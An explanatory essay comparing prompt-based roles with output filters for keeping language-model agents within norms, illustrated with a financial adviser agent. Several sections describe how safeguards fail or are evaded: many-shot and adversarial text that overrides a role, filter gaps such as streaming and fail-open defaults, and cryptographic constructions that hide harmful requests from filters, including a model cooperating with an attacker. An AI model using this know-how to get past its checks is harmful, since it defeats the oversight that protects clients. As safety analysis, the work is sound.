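# Role conditioning and external output filters as ways to keep language-model agents within norms

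## Roles in the prompt and filters on the output

Companies give work to agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and want those agents to keep to norms such as laws, professional rules, house policies, or the limits of the job. Developers have two main ways to achieve this. Role conditioning adds a description of a role to the text the model works from, so that its replies fit the role. An output filter is a separate program or model that checks each reply before delivery and can block or replace it. A role takes only a few lines of text, while a filter adds delay and expense and sometimes stops a good reply, so developers have an obvious reason to ask whether a good enough role makes the filter unnecessary.

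### How a model produces a reply

A language model takes in a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. A whole reply y to a context x then has the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

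and the output distribution is the full set of these probabilities over possible replies. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides each token's raw score z by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities, p ∝ exp(z/T), so a low T makes the likeliest token win almost every time. Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, ran their role-playing agents at 0.7 to get natural, varied replies, and the model that scored them at 0.3 to get consistent marks. At 0.7 the same question can easily get two different answers, so one clean answer says little about how often a bad one turns up.

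Chat models receive their context in a fixed layout. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's instructions, usually including the role. Users normally do not see it. The conversation follows. The model becomes an agent once the developer connects it to tools. The model writes a request in a set format, a program executes it (a database lookup or a payment, for example), the result goes back into the context, and the loop repeats until the task is done. An agent can therefore break norms through its actions as well as through the text it writes.

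For example, a financial adviser agent that talks to a brokerage's clients, looks up their accounts and places orders must not guarantee returns. A similar norm applies to human brokers in the United States, whose regulator, FINRA, forbids firms and their staff to guarantee a customer against loss (*Improper Use of Customers' Securities or Funds*). FINRA's broader content standards rule out "promissory or exaggerated" claims, and InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies guidelines around AI, chatbot communications* reports that these standards cover AI-generated text too. FINRA also expects firms to supervise what their chatbots tell investors. In research, Shouqi and colleagues test an adviser barred from guaranteeing returns, and Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, list guaranteeing specific financial outcomes as a clear breach of their adviser's rules.

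### A label, a persona, a specification

"Giving the model a role" covers at least three different things, and studies do not always keep them apart.

The weakest role prompt is a bare label, such as "You are a financial adviser." A persona description adds traits, values, manner and limits. The adviser might become a cautious planner with twenty years' experience who dislikes hype and prefers to talk about risk first. A role specification adds explicit rules. Ghate and colleagues define one formally as a triple S = (ρ, 𝒫, κ), where ρ describes the role, 𝒫 is a set of principles, and κ gives the situation. Each principle pairs a statement in ordinary language with graded criteria for a clear breach, a partial violation and full adherence. For the adviser's honesty principle, guaranteeing an outcome is a clear breach, overstating certainty is a partial violation, and setting out risks next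 to benefits with suitable hedging is full adherence.

The system prompt that Ghate and colleagues print for the adviser names the role in one short sentence and gives nearly all the remaining space to principles, so its results are mostly evidence about written rules. This approach is close to policy prompting, which puts an organisation's rules in the prompt with or without a persona. Shouqi and colleagues define separate fields for the role, for a persona covering tone and emotional response, and for constraints, but the agent under test receives all of them together. If such an agent behaves well, researchers would need another run without the persona or without the rules to tell which caused the good behaviour.

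Prompting is the predominant way to assign a persona, according to the survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which attributes its appeal to simplicity, since it needs no training. The survey distinguishes this from personalisation, where the persona is the user's. The alternative to prompting is character training, which builds a persona into the model's weights so that no prompt has to evoke it. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the AI company Anthropic made this an explicit stage of training with Claude 3.

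In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) propose persona descriptions as the foundation for any agent that takes part in social life. They argue that a label such as "caregiver" is too abstract to settle how the agent should read a situation, resolve a trade-off, or stay consistent from one meeting to the next. Lists of norms make duties and prohibitions explicit but capture little of an agent's orientation or style. A persona description can carry motives and priorities in a form that a language model readily uses.

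The proposed description has named fields rather than a prose character sketch. The fields are divided into a stable Persona Core (role, enduring traits, values, boundaries, long-lived commitments) and a changing Persona State (current priorities, the state of a relationship, relevant memories). Software outside the model stores the changing facts and inserts an up-to-date selection each time the model deliberates. For the adviser, "never promises returns" would belong in the core, and "this client lost money last spring and is anxious" in the state.

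Gürcan and Challenger say that personas are not sufficient for this. Their scheme still requires norms, relationships and memory, and it adds planning modules and mechanisms that enforce institutional boundaries, because a language model does not by itself guarantee that commitments last. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but they call for one that compares persona-based agents with agents that have only labels or outside rules. The paper makes a reasonable argument for writing better roles, but it does not support dropping the control layer, which is part of the proposal.

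### Why a role changes replies at all

Anthropic has published the most developed account of why a few sentences of description might change more than a model's tone. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) start from pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict how documents continue. Predicting a novel or a forum argument well requires some representation of the people in it, so the model learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. The helpful chatbot, "the Assistant", is another of these personas.

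The formal version in *The persona selection model* is roughly Bayesian. Pre-training yields a distribution over personas. Post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into a product, acts like evidence: each example of the Assistant answering in a certain way raises the weight of the characters who would answer that way and lowers the others. What comes out is still a distribution, and whatever the context contains at the time of use conditions it further. One simple way to write this down is

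P(reply | context) = Σ P(persona | context) · P(reply | persona, context)

with the sum running over personas. A role in the system prompt works on the first factor. Suppose the prompt contains only the adviser label. The training text presumably holds careful planners, but it also holds salesmen with a sure thing, and the label fits both. A fuller description shifts weight towards the planners, and an explicit rule against guarantees probably shifts it further. Some weight may well stay on the salesmen, and even a careful planner can have a careless day.

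Much of the evidence for this account concerns training. In one experiment by Betley and others, a model trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain this as the model inferring what sort of person slips vulnerabilities into code. Work by Chen and others is more useful for understanding role prompts. They located patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and found that amplifying these patterns produces the matching behaviour. System prompts, worked examples in the context and further training all shift these patterns. A prompt therefore seems to act on some of the same internal mechanisms as training, though less permanently.

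This is still a hypothesis. In the discussion of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that most of the evidence could have gone the other way and still have counted in its favour. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to support the hypothesis. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples looked egregious, and pointed to a clearer case in which a model trained on archaic bird names began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The commenter admitted that this result was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance. That seems a fair request, since the hypothesis has not yet been shown to predict new results as well as it explains known ones.

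The paper also leaves open how complete this account is. On one view it discusses, the network is a neutral simulator and only the persona has purposes. On another, the network has goals of its own and wears the persona as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching personas. For example, a model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch, for that one topic, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case the system misleads even though no persona is dishonest, so a developer who had carefully specified an honest adviser would have no protection against it.

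Even if the account is complete, role conditioning has a more everyday limit, because the context contains the user's words as well as the developer's. If a system prompt is evidence about which character is speaking, a long conversation can supply contrary evidence. One known attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. *The persona selection model* explains these examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

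### What a filter is and where it sits

A filter acts on outputs already sampled from the model and does not change the model's output distribution. There are three common ways to build one.

A coded rule is ordinary software, such as a search for forbidden phrases or a cap on the size of an order. It is fast and predictable and needs little computing power, but it handles language badly. A rule that blocks any reply containing "guarantee" will stop the adviser from telling a client "I can't guarantee that", which the adviser ought to say, but will allow "you simply cannot lose money on this one". Shouqi and colleagues use pattern matching to score replies, and their patterns for a health assistant that must not diagnose include the words "you have", which also appear in harmless sentences.

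A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score texts, and the developer sets the score above which the system acts. Lowering this threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable replies. A classifier can handle paraphrase, but someone has to collect examples for the norm it enforces.

The remaining option is a prompted judge, a second language model with instructions to check the first. It needs no training data, and a developer can write its instructions directly from the role description. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a check, called a "guardrail", is a function that returns a verdict. The sample code uses a second agent to decide whether a user wants help with maths homework. A judge requires another model call and, as a language model, has its own output distribution.

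Where a check runs matters as much as what type of check it is. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks on the user's request before the main model runs, checks that validate or redact the final output, checks on tool use, and pauses for a person or policy to approve a sensitive action. An action guard checks a proposed tool call before it runs. For the adviser, the output filter would have to catch the promise of returns, and the action guard would have to catch the order that puts a retired client's savings into one stock.

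| Filter's response | What happens in the adviser example |
|---|---|
| Block | The client receives an error or a standard refusal |
| Replace | The software masks or rewrites the offending part, and the rest goes through |
| Ask for a retry | The model receives the objection and drafts again |

Retrying keeps the conversation going but takes longer. Ghate and colleagues use a retry loop in their test setup. A monitor model checks every message from a simulated user, and the loop regenerates any message that fails and ends the conversation after three failed attempts. The loop revised 16% of the messages. OpenAI's action guards can likewise reject a tool call with a message.

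Implementation details can make a good filter ineffective. In the same toolkit, OpenAI runs output checks only on the last agent in a workflow. Action guards cover the functions a developer defines, but OpenAI notes that several built-in tools, including the one that runs shell commands, bypass them. Developers can have the checks finish before any text is shown, or stream the text while the checks run. With streaming, a client may read the guarantee before the filter halts it. If a check crashes, OpenAI's guardrails package by default continues as though the check had found nothing, but developers can choose a stricter setting that raises an error instead.

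### Which norm the filter checks

Many ready-made filters target harms such as violence, weapons and abuse. A harm filter would probably not flag "this fund pays eight per cent a year, guaranteed", because the sentence is polite and contains nothing dangerous. It is wrong because an adviser wrote it to a client. Ghate and colleagues make the same point about tutors, whose specification forbids handing over complete solutions even though a worked solution is not generally harmful.

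Organisational policies are even more local. Shouqi and colleagues test a customer-support agent that must not promise refunds without authorisation or change an account before verifying identity. Ghate and colleagues include a web agent that handles customer records under rules about user consent and whose instructions take priority. A general filter can contain such rules only if someone writes them in.

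Norms of different kinds can also conflict. One role in *RoleFUZZER* is a game villain, whose specification requires the character to stay menacing while respecting a player's signal to stop. A filter tuned to catch threats might block menacing lines that the role requires.

A filter that receives only the latest reply cannot enforce some norms. The adviser's fiduciary duty, as Ghate and colleagues write it, forbids personal recommendations until the adviser understands the client's goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. "Move a third of this into bonds" may be sound advice or a clear breach, depending on what was said several messages earlier. A role has a structural advantage here because the model has the conversation in its context, while a filter has it only if the developer passes it along. The model may still fail to take the earlier messages into account.

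### When a role could replace a filter

Comparing the two methods requires both a violation rate and a false-block rate. The violation rate is the share of replies, actions or conversations that break a norm. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable requests, replies or actions that the system refuses or blocks. A role could replace a filter only if, in the conditions where people will use the agent, the violation rate is no higher without the filter at a similar false-block rate.

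The comparison has to include the false-block rate because an agent can avoid every violation by refusing to help. An adviser given a strict enough role might refuse to discuss returns at all. Those refusals count against the role just as wrongly blocked replies count against the filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a thousand conversations the role alone lets through 20 guarantees and wrongly refuses 10 clients, while the filtered agent lets through 5 guarantees and wrongly blocks 60 replies. Neither is clearly better yet. The tester should loosen the filter until it also wrongly blocks about 10, then count the guarantees again.

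Comparing a role with a filter, each on an otherwise plain agent, is a fair test of the two methods, but a company that already runs both has to decide whether to switch the filter off. A filter that only blocks can remove violations from what the client receives but cannot add any, so switching it off makes sense only if the role leaves it almost nothing to catch or if it stops too many good replies. Probability theory limits what either method can guarantee in advance, but the size of the gap in a working system has to be measured.

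Violation rates can differ considerably depending on whether a study counts replies or conversations. If 1% of replies contain a violation, and replies are independent, then about 8% of eight-reply conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077). Ghate and colleagues score each eight-turn conversation by its worst moment, so their rates will look high next to those of a study that counts single replies. The threshold also matters, since counting partial breaches as well as clear ones raises the rate.

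Most of this research identifies violations with a prompted judge, the same kind of tool that serves as a filter. The judge in *RoleFUZZER* matched each human annotator on the three-level scale 76.1% of the time, about as often as the annotators matched each other (77.0%), and agreement on clear breaches reached 90.7%. That agreement is respectable, but it is too low for a gap of two or three points between a role and a filter on borderline conduct to be convincing. Using one model as both filter and scorer would be a worse problem, because the scorer would tend to miss the same violations as the filter.

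"Conditions of use" is probably the easiest part of the test to skip. A brokerage's clients include people who ask one question and leave, people who come back anxious every evening for a month, and a few who will try to extract a promise they can take to a lawyer. If a role holds with the one-question clients, that doesn't show it will hold with the others.

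## What probability theory says each method can do

Role conditioning changes how likely each reply is, while a filter removes replies after the model generates them. A short formula for each shows what it can guarantee.

### Reweighting and truncation

Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives reply y to a client's message when the prompt contains no role, and let r be the text of a role. By Bayes' rule,

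p(y | r) ∝ p(y) · p(r | y)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products must be divided by their total to add up to one. The factor p(r | y) is the probability of finding this role description in front of a conversation in which the agent answers y. For a cautious financial adviser, it is large when y sets out the risks and small when y is "you simply cannot lose". The role thus multiplies the probability of each reply y by the weight p(r | y). A real model's probabilities with and without a role need not obey Bayes' rule exactly, but the ratio of the two can serve as the weight, and the argument still holds.

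A weight removes a reply only if it is exactly zero, and a language model does not produce exact zeros. The model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax, which uses an exponential and so is always positive. Every token therefore keeps some probability, and so does every reply, including the forbidden ones. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about further training, which can make a sequence rarer but cannot eliminate it. Character training therefore has the same limit as a role in the prompt.

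Softmax alone gives every possible reply a nonzero probability, but a brokerage will never see a reply whose probability is 10⁻³⁰. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which sets the probability of those tokens to exactly zero but doesn't rule out whole categories of misconduct. The softmax argument therefore shows that violations can't be ruled out with certainty, but it doesn't determine how often they occur.

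Now suppose that a perfect filter passes exactly the permitted replies, and that the software draws again after every rejection. The client then receives replies with probability

p(y | pass) = p(y) / Z if y is permitted, and 0 if it is forbidden

where Z is the total probability of all permitted replies. This operation is truncation. The forbidden replies are gone, and the permitted ones keep their proportions, so a reply that was twice as likely as another is still twice as likely. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), no other method preserves all these proportions.

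Truncation is also the smallest change that satisfies the norm. Kim and colleagues measure change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign. For any distribution q that never produces a forbidden reply,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_pass) − ln Z

where p_pass is the truncated distribution. The term −ln Z is the same for every q, and the other term falls to zero only when q is the truncated distribution itself. If 2% of an agent's replies are violations, −ln Z is about 0.02, so perfect enforcement would barely disturb the agent.

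Filtering takes an average of 1/Z drafts per delivered reply, where Z is the probability that a draft passes. At a 2% violation rate that is 1.02 drafts, but the number becomes large when the model rarely satisfies the constraint. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, a small model had to write a short text containing the word "amazing", which it did about once in 435 attempts. An instruction in the prompt raised the success rate sharply without any training, and the filter then rejected any texts that still lacked the word. The instruction also made the texts more alike than those produced by filtering alone, and the required word tended to appear nearer the beginning. The experiment used a plain written requirement and no persona, but it illustrates a sensible way to combine the methods, in which the prompt makes acceptable drafts common and the filter rejects the rest.

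Real filters are not perfect. If s(y) is the chance that a filter passes reply y, then

p(y | pass) ∝ p(y) · s(y)

The formula for an imperfect filter has the same form as the formula for a role. Both reweight the model's possible replies, so any violation the filter sometimes misses remains possible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the constraint only as the filter tests it, so a filter that misjudges replies can still let bad ones through.

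Roles and filters differ in where their weights come from. A role's weights come from the model that writes the reply, working from a context that the client helps to write. A filter's weights come from a separate program. If that program is a coded rule, some weights can be exactly zero. For example, a cap on order size makes larger orders impossible, provided that every order passes through it. A filter can therefore guarantee compliance only with norms that someone can write as code. For other norms, it only encourages good conduct, as a role does.

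### What small rates add up to

Suppose an agent breaks a norm in 2% of its replies, and giving it a role cuts this to 0.5%. A filter that catches 90% of violations would cut the rate to 0.2% without the role. With the role, it would cut the rate to 0.05%, provided it still catches 90% of the violations that remain. These rates are invented, but they show how a small risk per reply grows over many replies. The last column gives the chance of at least one violation in 100 replies, which is 1 − (1 − v)¹⁰⁰ for a violation rate v if replies are independent.

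| Set-up | Violations per reply | At least one in 100 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 87% |
| Role only | 0.5% | 39% |
| Filter only | 0.2% | 18% |
| Both, failures independent | 0.05% | 5% |
| Both, failures moderately correlated | 0.13% | 12% |
| Both, failures overlapping completely | 0.2% | 18% |

Even with a role that prevents three violations out of four, a run of a hundred replies has a 39% chance of containing a guarantee that the adviser should not have given. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on the norm, because a slip in tone does little harm but a single unlawful promise to a client may be expensive.

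The right-hand column assumes that replies are independent. If violations cluster, so that most clients see none and a few see many, the same average rate means fewer conversations with violations, but more violations in each of those. A brokerage with 0.5% bad replies might have a small problem with every client or a large problem with one client in two hundred, and it cannot tell which from the average alone.

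### When both methods fail on the same cases

The 5% figure holds only if the filter works as well on the violations that remain under the role as it does on violations in general. This is doubtful, because a role presumably removes blatant violations first, and those are the easiest for a filter to catch. The remaining violations may be subtler, such as saying "clients in this fund have never had a losing year" to somebody who has just asked whether their savings are safe.

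A standard formula puts a number on the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use it for pairs of safeguards that fail with probabilities a and b:

P(both fail) = ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, and it is zero when they are independent. In the example, the plain agent would break the norm in 2% of replies. The role fails to prevent 25% of these violations and the filter misses 10%. With ρ = 0, both fail on 2.5% of them, which gives the 0.05% in the table. With ρ = 0.3, both fail on about 6.4%, the overall rate rises to 0.13%, and the chance of a violation in a hundred replies more than doubles to 12%. At ρ ≈ 0.58, the highest value these failure rates allow, the role fails to prevent every violation that the filter misses, so it adds nothing to the filter, at least for this norm.

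The formula is exact only for two checks on the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that deployed safeguards usually run in sequence, and that a safeguard that alters the prompt also changes what the next one receives. A role likewise changes what the filter receives. A persona that makes the adviser smoother could turn a crude promise that the filter would have caught into a polished one that it misses. The combination could then leave more violations than the filter alone.

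How large is the overlap in practice? There are measurements for pairs of filters, though not for a persona paired with a filter. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested action guards on 560 proposed agent actions that ought to have been blocked. The guards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four prompted judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, so independent failures would have left 1.1% that both missed. The actual figure was 5.2%. The rules and one of these judges missed 13.4% and 10.5% separately and 1.3% together, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. (These figures count an action as caught if the guard sent it to a person for review.)

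The results suggest pairing unlike methods, though Yang is cautious about this conclusion. The study detected no correlation between rules and judges, but that does not prove independence, and a test designed to establish independence failed. A check can also perform poorly even if it fails independently of its partner: the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud-computing and identity cases they did not target. The study also did not test actions adapted to get past the guards.

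Part of the overlap arises because some cases are hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and compared which harmful requests got past each. Adjusting for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards (excluding pairs with the strongest one, which blocked nearly everything). Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty, and Yang concludes that the share cannot be determined from the data.

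This problem long predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Defence in depth, which means layering imperfect protections so that one catches what another misses, works best when the protections fail in different cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs defence in depth because no single technique is reliable enough, and examines how far the techniques share failure modes.

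A role and a prompted judge both rely on a language model's reading of the situation, and on the same reading if the developer uses the same model for both. Their failures therefore probably overlap more than those of a role and a coded rule, but we can't infer by how much. A developer can easily check this by running the filter on violations the agent commits with its role in place, instead of trusting a catch rate measured on other bad replies.

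### How much text it takes to outweigh a role

The example so far uses fixed violation rates. A client who argues, pleads or sets traps changes the context, and so changes the rates. The best-known theory of this effect comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

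P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is ill-behaved and P₊ well-behaved with respect to some norm. The idea is close to the sum over personas in *The Persona Selection Model*, with all personas sorted into two groups. Three quantities describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. A well-trained model has a very small α.
- β measures how distinguishable the components are. It is a lower bound on the average evidence, in units of log-odds, that each further sentence typical of P₋ gives in favour of P₋.
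- γ says how bad the ill-behaved component is. Wolf and colleagues score sentences from −1 to +1, and the expected score under P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.

The argument is again Bayes' rule. Text that P₋ would be more likely to produce than P₊ shifts the weights towards P₋. If each hostile sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, then after k sentences

odds of P₋ = α / (1 − α) · e^(βk)

Because an exponential eventually outgrows any fixed starting disadvantage, for any nonzero α, however small, some finite prompt brings the model's expected score down as close to γ as one likes. Wolf and colleagues prove this and extend it to three common protections. In the table, ε is the score's remaining distance from γ.

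| Situation | Length of hostile text that suffices |
|---|---|
| A single prompt | (1/β) · (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) |
| A protective text comes first | Longer, roughly in proportion to the length of the protective text |
| The hostile text arrives during a conversation | Longer, roughly in proportion to what the model itself has written |
| The system draws n replies and delivers the best | Longer by (ln n)/β |

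The second row matters most for role conditioning, because a role description is one kind of protective text. A role helps by a finite amount, and enough adversarial text cancels its effect. The conversation result is more encouraging than it looks, because each time an agent politely declines, its refusal adds evidence for the well-behaved component to the context, giving a hostile user more to overcome.

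To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the odds of the ill-behaved component start at 1 to 1,000, each hostile sentence multiplies them by e^0.5 (about 1.65), and a role divides the starting odds by 20.

| Hostile sentences | Weight of P₋ without the role | Weight of P₋ with the role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 14 | 52% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 52% |
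| 26 | 99.8% | 96% |

The odds that the agent is in the wrong component are about even after 14 hostile sentences without the role and after 20 with it. A role that makes the agent twenty times safer at the start therefore delays this point by six sentences, since ln 20 / 0.5 ≈ 6. The table also shows why short tests overstate how well a role works. After ten hostile sentences, the agent with the role still looks almost perfect, even though its odds are about even ten sentences later.

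The best-of-n result covers only a system that must deliver one of its n drafts, so it does not show that all filters fail in the same way. If all the drafts are bad, such a system delivers a bad one even when its selector scores them perfectly. A filter that can withhold every draft and send a refusal avoids this problem. It also need not read the hostile text. Suppose a conversation has pushed the agent to a violation rate of 50%, and a filter that reads only the latest reply still catches 90% of violations. Then 5% of all replies are violations that get through, compared with 0.2% in ordinary use and 50% with the role alone. A judge that reads the entire conversation loses some of this protection, because the hostile text is in its context too.

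### How far to trust the mixture

Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, so treating the model as a mixture assumes almost nothing. The substantial assumption, which concerns β, is that each further sentence of hostile text adds evidence about which component is answering. This may not hold in a chat system, where people do say unpleasant things to well-behaved assistants and the assistants stay well-behaved. If both components assign about the same probability to such messages from users, the messages barely change the odds between the components. Training a model to treat the user's words differently from the developer's could have this effect. A mixture can still describe such a model, but the theorems no longer apply to it.

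Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. No method exists for extracting the true components, so they used a copy of the model trained towards bad behaviour as a stand-in for P₋. On one trait, agreeableness, the model's replies shifted after about three hostile sentences, which matched the length they estimated from the fitted curve. Llama's default protective prompt, which is a general instruction to behave well rather than a persona, delayed the shift by about one sentence. Their estimates of β for this family of models run from 5 to 20, so the value of 0.5 in the invented example is low by comparison. A handful of sentences was enough to shift the replies even though the same estimates put the starting odds of the ill-behaved component between one in tens of millions and one in ten trillion.

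These results come from one older model family and two traits, and the stand-in component may differ from anything inside the original model. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the same model before its safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text.

More recent work supports the odds picture but changes the arithmetic. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues filled the context of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. Only the examples conveyed the character, with no written role or rules.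 As the number of examples grew, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, which is what Bayesian updating predicts. Their fitted model, which also covers direct changes to the network's internal activity, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

However, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. In their formula, the log-odds rise with N^(1−δ), where N is the number of examples and δ is a positive discount, so each further example adds less than the one before. If N hostile sentences in the invented example add 0.5 · √N to the log-odds instead of 0.5 · N, even odds arrive after about 190 sentences without the role and about 390 with it. The role therefore delays even odds by about 200 sentences instead of six. Wolf and colleagues show that their main result still holds if β shrinks in a similar way, so a long enough prompt still exists, though it may be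 longer than most clients will write or than the model's context can hold.

Bigelow and colleagues tested small models with yes-or-no questionnaires, which is very different from advising an anxious client. Still, the two papers together suggest that the benefit of a role depends heavily on a discount rate, which developers would have to measure for each model.

Wolf and colleagues prove that misaligning text exists and give a length that is sufficient, though a shorter text might also be enough. They do not show how often a brokerage's ordinary clients write such text. Their guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, not a whole course of conduct. Experiments are needed to measure how far agents drift in ordinary conversation and how well they resist deliberate attack.

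### Violations that no filter can compute

Filters have their own impossibility result, which rests on cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for certain models constructed in the paper, a developer could not make a powerful but untrusted model safe with external filters.

Their main theorem concerns prompt filters, which check a user's request before the model receives it. A developer normally wants such a filter to use much less computation than the model, and the proof exploits this difference. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but takes a known, long time to solve, even with many computers in parallel. The classic example starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes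 knows a shortcut to the answer, but as far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles exist, there is a model and a supply of harmful requests that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The puzzle hides the harmful content until someone completes a long computation, which only the model has time to do.

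A faster filter would not always help. If the model and the malicious user share a secret key, or the model holds a secret key and the user knows the matching public key, then no filter running in polynomial time can detect the harmful requests. Polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation, grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions than those based on time-lock puzzles, but they require the model to cooperate with its attacker.

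The theorem on output filters bears more directly on whether a role can replace a filter. It is also stronger in one respect, since it holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues imagine a harmfulness oracle that stands in for the outside world and determines how much damage a reply does, and they assume that neither the model nor the filter can consult it. They then construct a model and an oracle for which no efficient filter can tell harmful replies from safe ones, because working out the harm from the text would take more computation than any feasible filter can do.

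This theorem does not apply to many norms. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. The sentence "This fund is guaranteed to pay eight per cent" plainly breaks the adviser's rule, and no puzzle hides the violation, so a filter that misses it is badly built. The theorem matters for norms about consequences. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. An adviser's duty to act in the client's interest may be similar, if the harm in a complicated portfolio shows only years later.

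Ball and colleagues concede that the models in the proofs behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones, such as the flaw that let a thief steal more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a fair warning against claiming that a filter makes any model safe. The proofs don't show how often a given filter will miss a given violation, and they aren't evidence that commercial agents hide puzzles in their replies.

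The paper concludes that intelligence and judgment cannot be separated, but its proofs do not show that judgment belongs in the role. A model built to carry out concealed instructions would do so whatever persona its prompt gave it. If anything, the theorems are a reason to narrow what the agent may do. The prompt-filter proofs need a large variety of innocent requests among which harmful ones can be hidden. An agent that can only choose from a short menu of approved actions leaves much less room for concealment, and an action guard can check a cap on order size without predicting anything about the world.

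### Harm rates that levelled off

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, try to connect this theory with measurements. They start from the same fact as the softmax argument, that training that only reweights replies leaves every harmful reply possible. They then argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times per prompt cannot remove all harm.

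In the experiment, they sent open models prompts about cybersecurity and prompts from a public collection of unsafe requests. Each filter could draw up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 replies and then had to choose one. These are the rates of harmful replies for the simplest filter, which picked the reply with the lowest risk score:

| Model | 1 draft | 16 drafts | 64 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
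| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other filter designs gave similar curves, and another that combined several checks also failed to reach zero. The main experiment did not vary the role. In a small separate comparison, Dutt and colleagues tested five commercial and open models with no protection, with safety instructions in the system prompt, and with those instructions plus a keyword filter. Every model produced some harmful output under at least one of the three conditions. This result provides little evidence about whether the instructions could have replaced the filter.

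The measure of harm is the weakest part of the study. A program labelled replies as harmful if they contained signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or the vocabulary of software exploits, and took account of phrases typical of refusals. Sound advice on preventing a common attack could easily contain the same words. If there are many such false alarms, part of the remaining 9% or 26% is harmless, and no filter should remove it. The program can also miss harmful replies, because dangerous advice in plain language may contain none of the listed words. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used no human ratings.

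The filters also scored risk by keywords, which makes the levelling-off harder to interpret. If each draft had a 42% chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt, and the filter could recognise a harmless one, all sixteen drafts would be harmful about once in a million prompts. The measured rate was 28%. Either the small model answered some prompts harmfully nearly every time, or the filter's score often disagreed with the label. We cannot tell which from the published rates.

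The filters in the main experiment also selected a reply every time instead of withholding one. If all 64 drafts for a prompt are harmful, a selecting filter must deliver a harmful reply, while a blocking filter could send a refusal. The theoretical claim should likewise be limited to filters that must select a reply, because a filter that always returns a fixed refusal has a harm rate of zero (and a false-block rate of 100%). A fairer test would let the filters block replies and would count false blocks.

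The rates may still have been falling. For the largest model, going from 16 to 64 drafts cut the rate of labelled harm from 12% to 9%. The theory also doesn't predict that the rate will level off above zero. The bound depends on the number of queries, and for one class of filters it shrinks in proportion to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful category and m is the number of queries. That is compatible with a rate that keeps falling slowly towards zero, with each further reduction needing more queries.

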